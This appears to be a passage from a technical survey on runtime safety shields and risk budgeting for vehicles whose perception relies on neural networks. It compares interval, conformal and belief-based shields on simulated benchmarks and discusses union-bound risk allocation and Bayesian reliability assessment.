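The shield permits an action only if the system can still avoid failure from every set that may follow. If the model includes everything that can happen, the system never fails. In six simulated tasks, an agent learning by trial and error failed in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training runs without the shield and in none with it. At the junction, however, "clear" is a possible output on either road, so the set always contains both roads and the car never drives on.

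This guarantee also depends on knowing which outputs are impossible, and a finite test cannot establish that. If an engineer treated every error not yet seen as possible, the network's outputs would give the shield no information.

A shield can instead keep a *belief*, which gives each state a probability based on all actions and outputs so far. A Markov decision process with a hidden state is called a POMDP, for "partially observable", and the belief is the standard way to summarise its history. (It doesn't have to come from a table of error rates. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, use an image classifier's probabilities to update it.) The shield adds up the belief in all states where Ω permits the action, and permits the action if this score is at least a threshold β. After one "clear" output, the belief that the road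 is clear is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

so with a β of 0.6 the car drives on.

Scarbro and Mangal's interval shield replaces the two fixed probabilities with ranges. This produces a set of beliefs, and the shield uses the lowest score in the set. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) uses similar interval models to estimate risk during operation.

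The conformal shield permits only the actions that Ω permits in every state in the prediction set for the current image. If the set is {clear}, the car drives on, and if it is {clear, blocked}, the car waits. The shield does not use earlier images. Scarbro and colleagues have not yet proved a safety guarantee for this shield under imperfect perception, partly because the calibration images come from a different policy. They suggest repeatedly running the shielded system and recalibrating on the new images, but leave this to future work.

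### Updating a range of beliefs

Scarbro and Mangal explain the interval update using two unnamed states, which can stand for the clear and the blocked road. The belief that the road is clear starts between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network outputs "clear".

1. Apply the known dynamics to the beliefs. The road doesn't change, so the range is still 0.4 to 0.6.
2. Find the range for the probability of this output in each state. For a clear road, the data give 0.65 to 0.95 for "clear" and 0.10 to 0.30 for "blocked". The two must sum to one, which narrows the range for "clear" to 0.7 to 0.9. For a blocked road, the same reasoning gives 0.2 to 0.4.
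3. Multiply the belief in each state by the probability of the output there, and divide by the total. The lowest and highest results are

 0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538

 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.871

4. Compare the lowest score with β. Driving on is safe only on a clear road, so its score is 0.538. The shield blocks it if β is 0.6.

A second "clear" raises the range to between 0.671 and 0.968, which allows the car to drive on. With a β of 0.95, the interval shield needs six "clear" outputs in a row, while a shield that uses the fixed probabilities 0.8 and 0.3 needs four. Both counts assume that each output is new evidence, although a waiting car receives nearly the same image every time.

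One pair of numbers describes the whole set of beliefs when there are two states, but with more states the exact set soon becomes unmanageable. Each of its extreme points combines a corner of the old set with the upper or lower end of the output's probability in each state. With 16 states, each old corner gives up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, and after a second update the number can exceed four billion. Dividing by the total can also make the set nonconvex, so a mixture of two beliefs in the set may lie outside it.

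Scarbro and Mangal therefore enclose the exact set in a box, which stores a lowest and a highest belief for each state. They compute these limits with *linear programs*, which maximize or minimize a weighted sum under linear constraints. The update contains two nonlinear operations, which need different remedies.

One is the product of a belief y and an output probability w, both of which can vary. Four linear inequalities, known as a *McCormick envelope*, replace the product with a range that always includes it. For example, suppose y is between 0.4 and 0.6 and w is between 0.7 and 0.9. At y = 0.5 and w = 0.8, the inequalities allow any value from 0.39 to 0.41, while the true product is 0.40. When y and w are both at endpoints of their ranges, the inequalities allow only the exact product.

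The other is the division by the total. The *Charnes–Cooper transformation* replaces this division with a change of scale. In the calculation of the lowest belief above, the two products are 0.28 and 0.24. Multiplying everything by 1/0.52 turns them into 0.538 and 0.462, which sum to one. The scale factor becomes one more unknown in the program, so all the constraints stay linear.

TaxiNet has 16 states, so it needs at least 32 linear programs after each output, plus one for each action the shield checks. The box contains every belief in the exact set, so a shield that uses the box may block an action unnecessarily, but it never permits one that it would block using the exact set.

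A box can be too large because it discards relations between states. It may record that the beliefs in "left" and "right" are each between 0.2 and 0.4, but not that they are always equal. To estimate the excess on TaxiNet, Scarbro and Mangal compared the box with a sample of beliefs from inside the exact set. The lowest score in the box was on average about 0.05 below the lowest in the sample. The true average excess is at most that, because the lowest score in the sample can't be below the lowest in the exact set. But even 0.05 matters when β is 0.95, since an action with a true worst-case score of 0.97 could get 0.92 and fall below β. The update also lets the error rates change within their ranges at every step. Compared with a sample that used one fixed table per run, the average gap was 0.063, so protecting against changing rates seems to add little to the gap.

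### Four simulated systems

The main experiment uses four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Failure | States | Network outputs | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Leaving the taxiway or exceeding the heading limit | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Obstacle | Entering an obstacle cell on a 7 × 7 grid | 50 | 3 | 25 |
| CartPole | Moving a cart too far or letting its upright pole tip too far | 82 | 82 | 15 |
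| Refuel | Hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel | 344 | 29 | 30 |

TaxiNet uses error counts from the real network that Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed. Scarbro and Mangal trained their own network for CartPole. Obstacle and Refuel come from Carr and colleagues' tests, but Scarbro and Mangal made up the error rates for both. A trained controller could solve the original Refuel almost perfectly without a shield, so they made it harder by hiding the outputs that reveal a crash or an empty tank.

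Each benchmark has one controller, a neural network trained without a shield, which chooses each action based on the last ten outputs and actions. If the shield blocks its choice, the simulator picks a permitted action at random. In all four models γ is 1, so Ω permits only actions that cannot take the system out of the safe set. With perfect perception, no shielded run would fail, so every failure in the experiment comes from uncertainty about the state.

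The experiment includes two further shields. A memoryless shield computes a belief from the latest output alone. A sampling shield tracks 500 beliefs drawn from inside the exact set. This takes less computation than linear programming but may miss the worst belief, so the shield has no guarantee. Scarbro and Mangal ran each shield 200 times in each condition and, for the shields that use β, tried nine values from 0.50 to 0.95. Each run fails, gets stuck or completes all its steps safely.

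For each run in the random condition, the simulator draws a table of error rates from within the intervals. In the adversarial condition, a search looks for one table within the intervals that causes many failures. The true error rates lie within the intervals by construction in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't test whether intervals from labelled images contain the real rates. The simulator also draws each output independently given the state, so the experiment doesn't cover fog that lasts for a whole run.

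### The settings with the fewest failures

For each shield, Scarbro and Mangal first select the threshold with the fewest failures. In the random condition, this gives the following percentages of runs:

| Shield | TaxiNet: failed | Stuck | Completed | Obstacle: failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 25.5 | 21.5 | 53 | 5.5 | 80.5 | 14 |
| Sampling | 26.5 | 26.5 | 47 | 8.5 | 86 | 5.5 |
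| Fixed probabilities | 35.5 | 15.5 | 49 | 16 | 52.5 | 31.5 |
| Memoryless | 8.5 | 91.5 | 0 | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| Possible states | 9 | 91 | 0 | 1 | 99 | 0 |

The possible-states shield is useless on TaxiNet because it cannot rule out failure from any set of possible states. The network sometimes mistakes a right heading for a left one. When both are possible, either turn might exceed the heading limit, and going straight could take the aircraft off the taxiway. A state with a belief of 0.01% blocks an action just as one with a belief of 49% does. The failures (9%) presumably happen at the very start, since the shield permits no actions afterwards.

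On Obstacle, the interval shield fails about a third as often as the shield with fixed probabilities when both use a β of 0.95. The difference is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage on TaxiNet is less certain. The difference of ten percentage points is 2.2 standard errors, but it compares each shield's best result out of nine thresholds, which favours lucky runs. The interval shield's best threshold is 0.90. At 0.95, it failed in 34% of runs, compared with 35.5% for the shield with fixed probabilities, and it got stuck more often.

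In the adversarial condition, the interval shield again had fewer failures on TaxiNet, with 27% against 37.5%. But the search for a harmful table scored each candidate on only five runs, and it can't have found the worst one, because at a β of 0.95 the interval shield failed less often with the table it chose than with random ones. In a further adversarial test with eight interval widths and thresholds up to 0.90, the lowest failure rate was 27% for intervals, with 19.5% of runs getting stuck, and 29.5% for fixed probabilities, with 0.5% getting stuck. Together, the TaxiNet results suggest that intervals prevent some failures, though perhaps fewer than the main comparison shows.

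When the outputs nearly identify the state, the choice of shield hardly matters. On CartPole, every shield that Scarbro and Mangal could run there failed in at most 1.5% of random-condition runs and never got stuck. On Refuel, the fixed-probability, memoryless and sampling shields had no failures, but they got stuck in 84%, 97.5% and 100% of runs, respectively.

### The settings with the most completed runs

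A shield that blocks everything prevents failures but also prevents the machine from doing its job. If the engineer selects the threshold with the most completed runs instead, fixed probabilities often do better than intervals:

| Benchmark, random condition | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Fixed probabilities | 36% | 1% | 63% |
| TaxiNet | Intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
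| Obstacle | Fixed probabilities | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| Obstacle | Intervals | 20.5% | 48.5% | 31% |
| Refuel | Memoryless | 3% | 0% | 97% |
| Refuel | Fixed probabilities | 0.5% | 37.5% | 62% |

On TaxiNet, both shields now use a β of 0.90. Per hundred runs, the interval shield prevents 10.5 failures and causes 20.5 more stuck runs, so it is the better choice if a failure is more than about twice as bad as getting stuck. If a failure is more than about three times as bad, leaving the aircraft parked is better still, which counts as 100 stuck runs and no failures. Leaving a taxiway is surely far worse than stopping on one, so none of these shields would make this network fit for use. As Scarbro and Mangal note, a shield can't recover information that the sensor never supplied.

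The simulator replaces each blocked action with a random permitted one, which may be part of the problem. An emergency procedure designed for the aircraft, or a controller trained together with the shield, might complete more runs. The experiment used only one controller per benchmark, so it can't show how much of each result is due to the shield.

### The conformal shield on other data

Scarbro and Mangal compared the conformal shield with the others on TaxiNet's dynamics, but with the perception data from the earlier conformal study. There, a small robot with a camera took the aircraft's place on a simulated taxiway, and the researchers collected 5,500 images. The failure rates therefore can't be compared directly with those above. In the random condition, the percentages were:

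| Shield | Fewest failures: failed | Stuck | Completed | Most completed: failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 12.5 | 85.5 | 2 | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Intervals | 32 | 46 | 22 | 32 | 46 | 22 |
| Sampling | 48 | 26 | 26 | 50 | 21 | 29 |
| Fixed probabilities | 47 | 15 | 38 | 47 | 15 | 38 |

At a coverage level of 99.5%, the prediction sets are often so large that no single action is permitted in every state they contain, and only 2% of runs finish. At 95%, the shield never gets stuck but fails in three quarters of runs. Scarbro and Mangal tried only one other level, 99%, so an untested level between 95% and 99.5% may be a better compromise. There were six thresholds to choose from for the other shields.

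The conformal shield has less information, since it uses neither earlier images nor the relative likelihood of the states in a set. An engineer could add some history by carrying each set forward through the dynamics and keeping only the states that also appear in the next set. The chance of losing the true state would then add up over time, and at 99.5% coverage it could reach 10% over 20 steps.

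The confidence intervals printed for the three belief shields match 100 runs rather than the stated 200, so their results may be less precise than they seem. The simulator also draws outputs and prediction sets from the same data for each state as before, with no change in weather or camera. The comparison therefore does not test which shield copes better with a distribution shift, which was one of Scarbro and Mangal's reasons for preferring intervals.

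### The time each decision takes

On a server processor, one TaxiNet decision took 9.4 microseconds on average with fixed probabilities, 21.2 milliseconds with sampling and 83.1 milliseconds with intervals. The interval shield was almost 9,000 times slower than the fixed-probability shield, but could still make about twelve decisions a second.

The interval shield doesn't scale to larger models. Scarbro and Mangal couldn't run it in practice on CartPole, with 82 states, or on Refuel, with 344. Peper and colleagues verified their simulated systems using grids of between 576 and about 1,000 cells, which are too large for this type of interval shield. The sampling shield could handle Refuel but took 384 milliseconds per decision.

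The possible-states shield needs only microseconds during operation, because a program computes it in advance. That computation can be impossible, since n states form 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets, and on Refuel there were too many to explore. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides a model into parts and computes a shield for each, which made it possible to handle models a hundred times larger. Dividing the model doesn't help when the possible states require conflicting actions, as on TaxiNet.

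### From one step to a whole run

The interval shield comes with a nested guarantee. With confidence λ over the data, the probability that the system stays in the safe set for H steps is at least

(β × γ)^H

At each step, the permitted action is in Ω(s) for the true state s with probability at least β, and such an action keeps the system safe with probability at least γ. The proof multiplies these figures over all H steps. Since γ is 1 in the experiment, the guarantee is β^H. For TaxiNet's 20 steps, it compares with the observed results as follows:

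| β | Guaranteed to stay safe | Did not fail, random | Did not fail, adversarial | Completed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3.9% | 56.5% | 65% | 44.5% |
| 0.90 | 12.2% | 74.5% | 66.5% | 53% |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 66% | 73% | 39.5% |

The guaranteed probability of safety is far below the share of runs that didn't fail, because the proof makes three conservative assumptions. It assumes that every step only just meets the threshold, although permitted actions often score higher. It treats an action outside Ω as an immediate failure, although the aircraft may survive it. It also uses the worst error rates at every step. The guarantee is therefore a valid lower limit, but it doesn't predict how often the system will fail. Nor does it ensure that the aircraft makes progress, because a run in which the aircraft gets stuck counts as safe.

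Other shields with a limit per step have the same problem. Scarbro and colleagues consider a shield with perfect perception that permits only actions whose risk is at most λ (here a risk limit, not a confidence level). They prove that if the system never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With a limit of 10% per action, this bound reaches 88% after 20 steps. Calculating each action's risk over more future steps doesn't improve the bound.

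To guarantee 99% safety over 20 steps, β must be about 0.9995. The car at the junction would then need 15 "clear" outputs in a row before it could drive on. For a system that takes ten steps a second, a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour again allows a failure probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹² per step. Few networks could justify that much certainty. As β approaches 1, a belief shield becomes as strict as the possible-states shield.

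Analysing the whole shielded loop avoids this multiplication of worst cases. For their conformal shield, Scarbro and colleagues counted how often each prediction set occurred in each true state. They then used the PRISM model checker to calculate the probability of failing or getting stuck within a given number of steps, up to 30. The 30-step calculation took between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds, even under the assumption that the controller always chose the most harmful permitted action. The result is not a guarantee, because it relies on estimated frequencies. The same calculation is much harder for a belief shield, because its decisions depend on the whole history and the model would need a separate state for every possible belief.

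## Choosing a model for each part and adding up the risk

An engineer can choose an error model separately for each learned part of a vehicle and then combine the results into a single bound on the risk of failure.

### Five questions

The answers to five questions largely determine the choice:

1. Does physics or a proof limit the error? If so, a set model fits. If not, the largest error in the test data is no substitute for a limit. The engineer can work out how much error the control loop tolerates and count how often the error exceeds that.
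2. Are there labelled data for every state that matters? If so, she can calculate an interval for each error probability in each state. For a state without data, she has to collect some or show that the vehicle stays safe whatever the network outputs.
3. Can conditions change? Fixed probabilities then become wrong. Intervals have to include the rates in the worst permitted condition, and the vehicle has to avoid conditions that nobody has tested.
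4. How long is the horizon? Over many steps, a separate error limit for each step guarantees very little. For a long trip, it is better to bound the chance that anything goes wrong during the whole trip, or to prove that the vehicle can never leave a safe set.
5. Can the vehicle stop safely? If so, it can stop whenever an estimate is doubtful, at the cost of some time. If not, as with an aircraft about to touch down, getting stuck is also a failure and belongs in the bound.

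Fixed probabilities remain useful for comparing designs and for hardware with a long, stable record.

One example is a driverless shuttle on a fixed campus route. A classifier checks camera images for obstacles, a localiser matches laser scans to a map, and a small network with four inputs steers and brakes. A trip lasts 20 minutes, or 12,000 steps at ten steps per second, and the shuttle is slow enough to stop almost anywhere.

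| | Classifier | Localiser | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the error | None | For laser distances, but not for matching them to the map | A verifier can check all inputs in a chosen range |
| Labelled data | For common obstacles | For the whole route | Not needed inside that range |
| Possible changes | Light and weather | Parked vans that hide walls | Road users faster than the range allows |
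| Model | Intervals | Set, with a count of violations | Set, with a count of violations |

### Adding broken limits to the remaining risk

Suppose the engineer proves that the shuttle neither collides nor leaves its lane if three conditions hold: the position error stays below 1 m, no other road user exceeds 30 km/h, and the classifier detects each obstacle in at least one of five frames. The first two are her assumed limits. Let F be a failure during a trip and B the event that both limits hold throughout. Every trip either keeps both limits or breaks at least one, so

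P(F) = P(F and not B) + P(F and B) ≤ P(not B) + P(F and B)

In the inequality, every trip with a broken limit counts as a failure, so the probability of failure is at most the chance that any limit breaks plus the chance of a failure while all limits hold. The last term is zero when a set proof is complete, and it is the only term in a pure probability model, which has no limits to break.

*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) similarly divides the safety argument for a medical device. The control algorithm has to be safe if the learned part's output is correct, and a separate argument covers the learned part.

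He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose a less pessimistic version. They prove safety for a chosen set of scenarios, then sample scenarios outside that set and estimate how many end in failure. This helps when most violations are harmless, such as a single large error by the lane camera, but it requires a realistic simulator or many more real tests.

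With a budget of 10⁻³ per trip, the engineer could divide the risk as follows:

| Event during a trip | Largest permitted probability |
|---|---|
| The position error exceeds 1 m | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| A road user exceeds 30 km/h | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The classifier misses an obstacle in all five frames while both limits hold | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The brakes or other hardware fail | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | 1 × 10⁻³ |

An interval model can supply the classifier's figure. If the shuttle meets 20 obstacles per trip, the chance of missing any given one in five consecutive frames must be at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. That limit is met if the miss rate in every frame is below 10.8%, whatever happened in earlier frames. In fog the rate would be far higher, so the shuttle has to stop.

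The engineer could instead count all three perception and traffic events. If the data come from three separate test campaigns and all three bounds must hold together with 95% confidence, each bound is allowed a 1.67% chance of being wrong. Each campaign then needs about 13,650 trips without its event. If she records all three events on the same trips, she can treat "any of the three" as one event with a limit of 9 × 10⁻⁴, and 3,330 trips without any of them are enough.

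Driving the finished shuttle for 3,000 trips without a failure would support the whole budget directly, so adding up the parts saves no trips at this target. However, adding up the parts allows a safety driver to be in control while the engineer collects the data. *CUBICS* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the risk from individual learned components, calls this *shadow mode*, meaning that the component runs in the field but has no safety-relevant effect on the vehicle. The engineer can also reuse the recordings after changing the policy, as long as the new policy drives the shuttle through similar positions.

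### Why adding is safer than multiplying

The sum is another union bound, so it holds even if the events are not independent. With four events, it can be at most four times too high, because the chance that at least one of them happens is no smaller than the chance of the most likely one.

Multiplying failure probabilities can understate the risk. Suppose a collision requires both a camera and a laser scanner to miss an obstacle, and each does so on one trip in a thousand. If the misses are independent, both happen on one trip in a million. But if fog blinds both sensors on one trip in 10,000, that figure is at least a hundred times too low. Without evidence about how the misses depend on each other, the lowest safe upper bound is the smaller of the two probabilities, which here is one in a thousand.

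*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) treats a network's average error rate as sufficient if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. If the failures are related, the analysis should use a bound for the particular input.

Fixed shares can waste part of the budget. Groß and colleagues point out that one uncertain quantity may not need its full share at a given moment, while another slightly exceeds its share, so the system replaces it with a worst-case value. They suggest combining the uncertainties first and applying one limit to the result. In their car-following example, that means limiting the uncertainty of the calculated safe distance instead of the uncertainty of each quantity used to calculate it.

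### How much error a system tolerates

To turn a share of the budget into a requirement for a network, the engineer needs to know how the rest of the system reacts to the network's errors. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, start from a limit α on the probability that the whole system's cost exceeds a threshold c. They write this as

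Σ P(cost > c | l, z) × P(l | z) × P(z) < α, summed over all l and z

Here z is the type of situation, and l describes the module's error and how well its reported uncertainty matches that error. The designer estimates the first and last factors from data. The inequality then limits the middle factor, which is how often the module produces each kind of error.

Suppose α is 4%, and a system has a bad outcome in 1% of cases when the module's error is small and in 30% when it is large. The error can then be large in at most 10% of cases. If a better downstream component reduces the 30% to 10%, the limit rises to 33%.

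Deglurkar and colleagues applied the method to a system that warns pilots before landing if there are vehicles on the runway. A detector finds possible vehicles in camera images and gives each a confidence score, and a tracker combines these scores over time into a probability that the vehicle exists. They counted an outcome as bad if this probability was off by more than 0.4. In data from 12 landing scenarios, a tracker that used only the latest score worsened most sharply as the detector's calibration error increased. Two trackers that used the average and spread of recent scores tolerated more miscalibration.

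Their other system predicts the movements of a nearby car and plans a route around it. They tested it on 12,452 data points from real drives in Boston and Singapore, varying the reported uncertainty. One planner kept further from the other car as uncertainty rose, which made it safer but lowered its score on an overall measure that included progress and lane position. Another, which gave more weight to staying in its lane, usually did best when the uncertainty was near the middle of its scale. The right requirement for the prediction network therefore depends on the planner and on what counts as a failure.

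A second analysis measures how much disturbance a system tolerates. For the runway system, Deglurkar and colleagues made the images brighter or darker and calculated the share of brightness changes for which the average miss rate stayed below 45% and the false-positive rate below 11%:

| Tracker | Miss rate, normal images | Changes tolerated | False-positive rate, normal images | Changes tolerated |
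|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the scores | 21.7% | 93% | 4.8% | 80% |
| Latest score only | 28.6% | 22% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Recent scores, regression | 22.7% | 77% | 7.5% | 56% |
| Recent scores, histogram | 20.4% | 82% | 7.9% | 17% |

The tracker that ignored the scores tolerated the most changes by both measures, so using a network's uncertainty doesn't automatically make a system more robust. The 0% probably reflects an uncertain curve fitted to only 11 brightness levels, because the tracker with that result had a false-positive rate far below the limit on normal images.

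Deglurkar and colleagues acknowledge that they estimate their probabilities from data and analyze each decision separately, without following its effect on later inputs. The study gives no confidence intervals for the probabilities in the inequality. It helps designers compare components, but bounding the risk of collision would require those intervals and an analysis of the closed loop.

### Keeping confidence apart from risk

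In the shuttle's budget, the permitted risks add up to 10⁻³ per trip and, separately, the chances that the statistical bounds are wrong add up to 5%.

Suppose a fleet completes three million trips without a failure, which supports a bound of 10⁻⁶ per trip with 95% confidence. As with any nested claim, a wrong bound allows even certain failure, so someone who treats the 95% as the probability that the bound is right gets

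0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05

These two figures alone therefore don't support an overall failure probability below about 5%. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% would reduce that bound to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and require 13.8 million trips without a failure, only 4.6 times as many. But the calculation assumes that trips are independent and equally risky, and hardly anyone could be 99.9999% sure of that.

A Bayesian would reply that using the 5% discards most of the evidence from the test. A shuttle that fails once in 100,000 trips would complete three million without failure with a probability of about 10⁻¹³, so the test rules out certain failure. If all failure probabilities are equally likely under the prior, the chance of failure on the next trip after n clean trips is 1/(n + 2), or 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ here.

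This answer depends on the prior, and Salako and Muhammad (2025) measured how much in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They considered software that responds to separate demands and asked how many it must handle before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. They compared the uniform prior with the worst prior that gives the same probability to each of three ranges for the failure probability: below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and a second value, and above that value. They tried second values from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴.

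| Failures seen | Demands needed, uniform prior | Demands needed, worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 39,294 to 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 to 62,567 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 to 158,562 |

When no failures occur, the uniform prior reduces the required testing by a factor of eight to ten, but it does so through details that the assessor might not be able to justify. With some other choices of the second value, a single failure makes the claim impossible to support, however many successes follow. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies the same conservative approach to robots, starting from partial beliefs such as 90% confidence that the probability of catastrophic failure from a given state is below 0.001.

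The worst prior also depends on the question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that reusing the worst prior from one question for another gives overly optimistic results. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a shuttle's probability of failure per trip is at most 10⁻⁸, and the shuttle then completes three million trips without failure. The prior that minimises her confidence that this probability is at most 10⁻⁷ gives a 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ chance of failure on the next trip. The prior that maximises that chance gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁸.

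Both Bayesian calculations still assume independent trips. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can significantly affect conservative results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) replaces the assumption with partial beliefs about how likely successive results are to be positively or negatively correlated, and derives the worst case from those beliefs.

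The Bayesian reply is strongest when the whole vehicle has completed the trips. If a bound comes from separate component tests, there is no record of clean trips to limit how wrong it can be. In the braking example with fog, the true chance of a crash was more than 200,000 times the calculated bound, and nothing in the labelled frames indicated the error.

### The dispute over provable guarantees

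Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for learned components in safety-critical systems. Exact verification doesn't scale to the networks that industry uses, and testing finds faults without showing that none remain. An assessor also can't start from the belief that a network may be free of faults, because its failures are too easy to find.

They propose analysing the whole system and the learned component together, and running the network with a monitor. The monitor groups the network's past internal activity into boxes of similar cases that the network got right or wrong. It accepts a new output if the activity falls in a box of correct cases and rejects it if the box contains errors. Labelled data can be used to bound how often the network is wrong within a box and how often future inputs fall in the boxes. The result would be a nested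 claim, P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

This proposal is incomplete because Bensalem and colleagues leave the derivation that combines the two bounds to future work. They also concede that the claim is weaker than a proof that failures never occur, but they consider such a proof infeasible in an uncertain environment. A monitor, like a shield, can block more than necessary, so the approach suits vehicles that can stop.

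They describe a wider disagreement between a "binary" view, in which engineers establish a definite boundary of safe operation, and a "probabilistic" view, which they favour for complex systems with AI. He and colleagues also argue for proving that the remaining risk is below a threshold instead of proving that no failure can occur. Their theorem says that this risk is below the threshold if the sum of four quantities is:

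- the failure rate in simulation
- the sampling error in that rate
- the effect of differences between the simulated and the real vehicle
- the effect of differences between the simulated and the real environment

More simulation reduces only the sampling error. He and colleagues discuss ways to estimate the last two quantities but describe both as difficult.

Whether the total is credible therefore depends largely on the target. If a simulator omits a situation that causes a failure on one trip in a thousand, 3,000 real trips have a 95% chance of revealing it. Operators could check the shuttle's budget of 10⁻³ this way, but a total of 10⁻⁷ would depend on a model of the environment that few of them could test.

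*CUBICS* takes a more modest position. It notes that complete statistical evidence for a whole system is typically neither available nor required in current industrial practice. Safety cases instead combine numbers for selected components with qualitative arguments for the rest. The paper estimates how much each learned component contributes to the risk, weighted by how often each situation occurs, and avoids what it calls a "fragile" statistical model of the entire system. This approach is easier to support with data, but the claim about the whole vehicle still rests partly on judgement.

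Kelly (2026) argues in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that confidence in a safety argument should also change during operation as new evidence arrives. For the shuttle, one trip with a position error above 1 m would raise the number of trips needed to support the combined limit of 9 × 10⁻⁴ from 3,330 to about 5,270.
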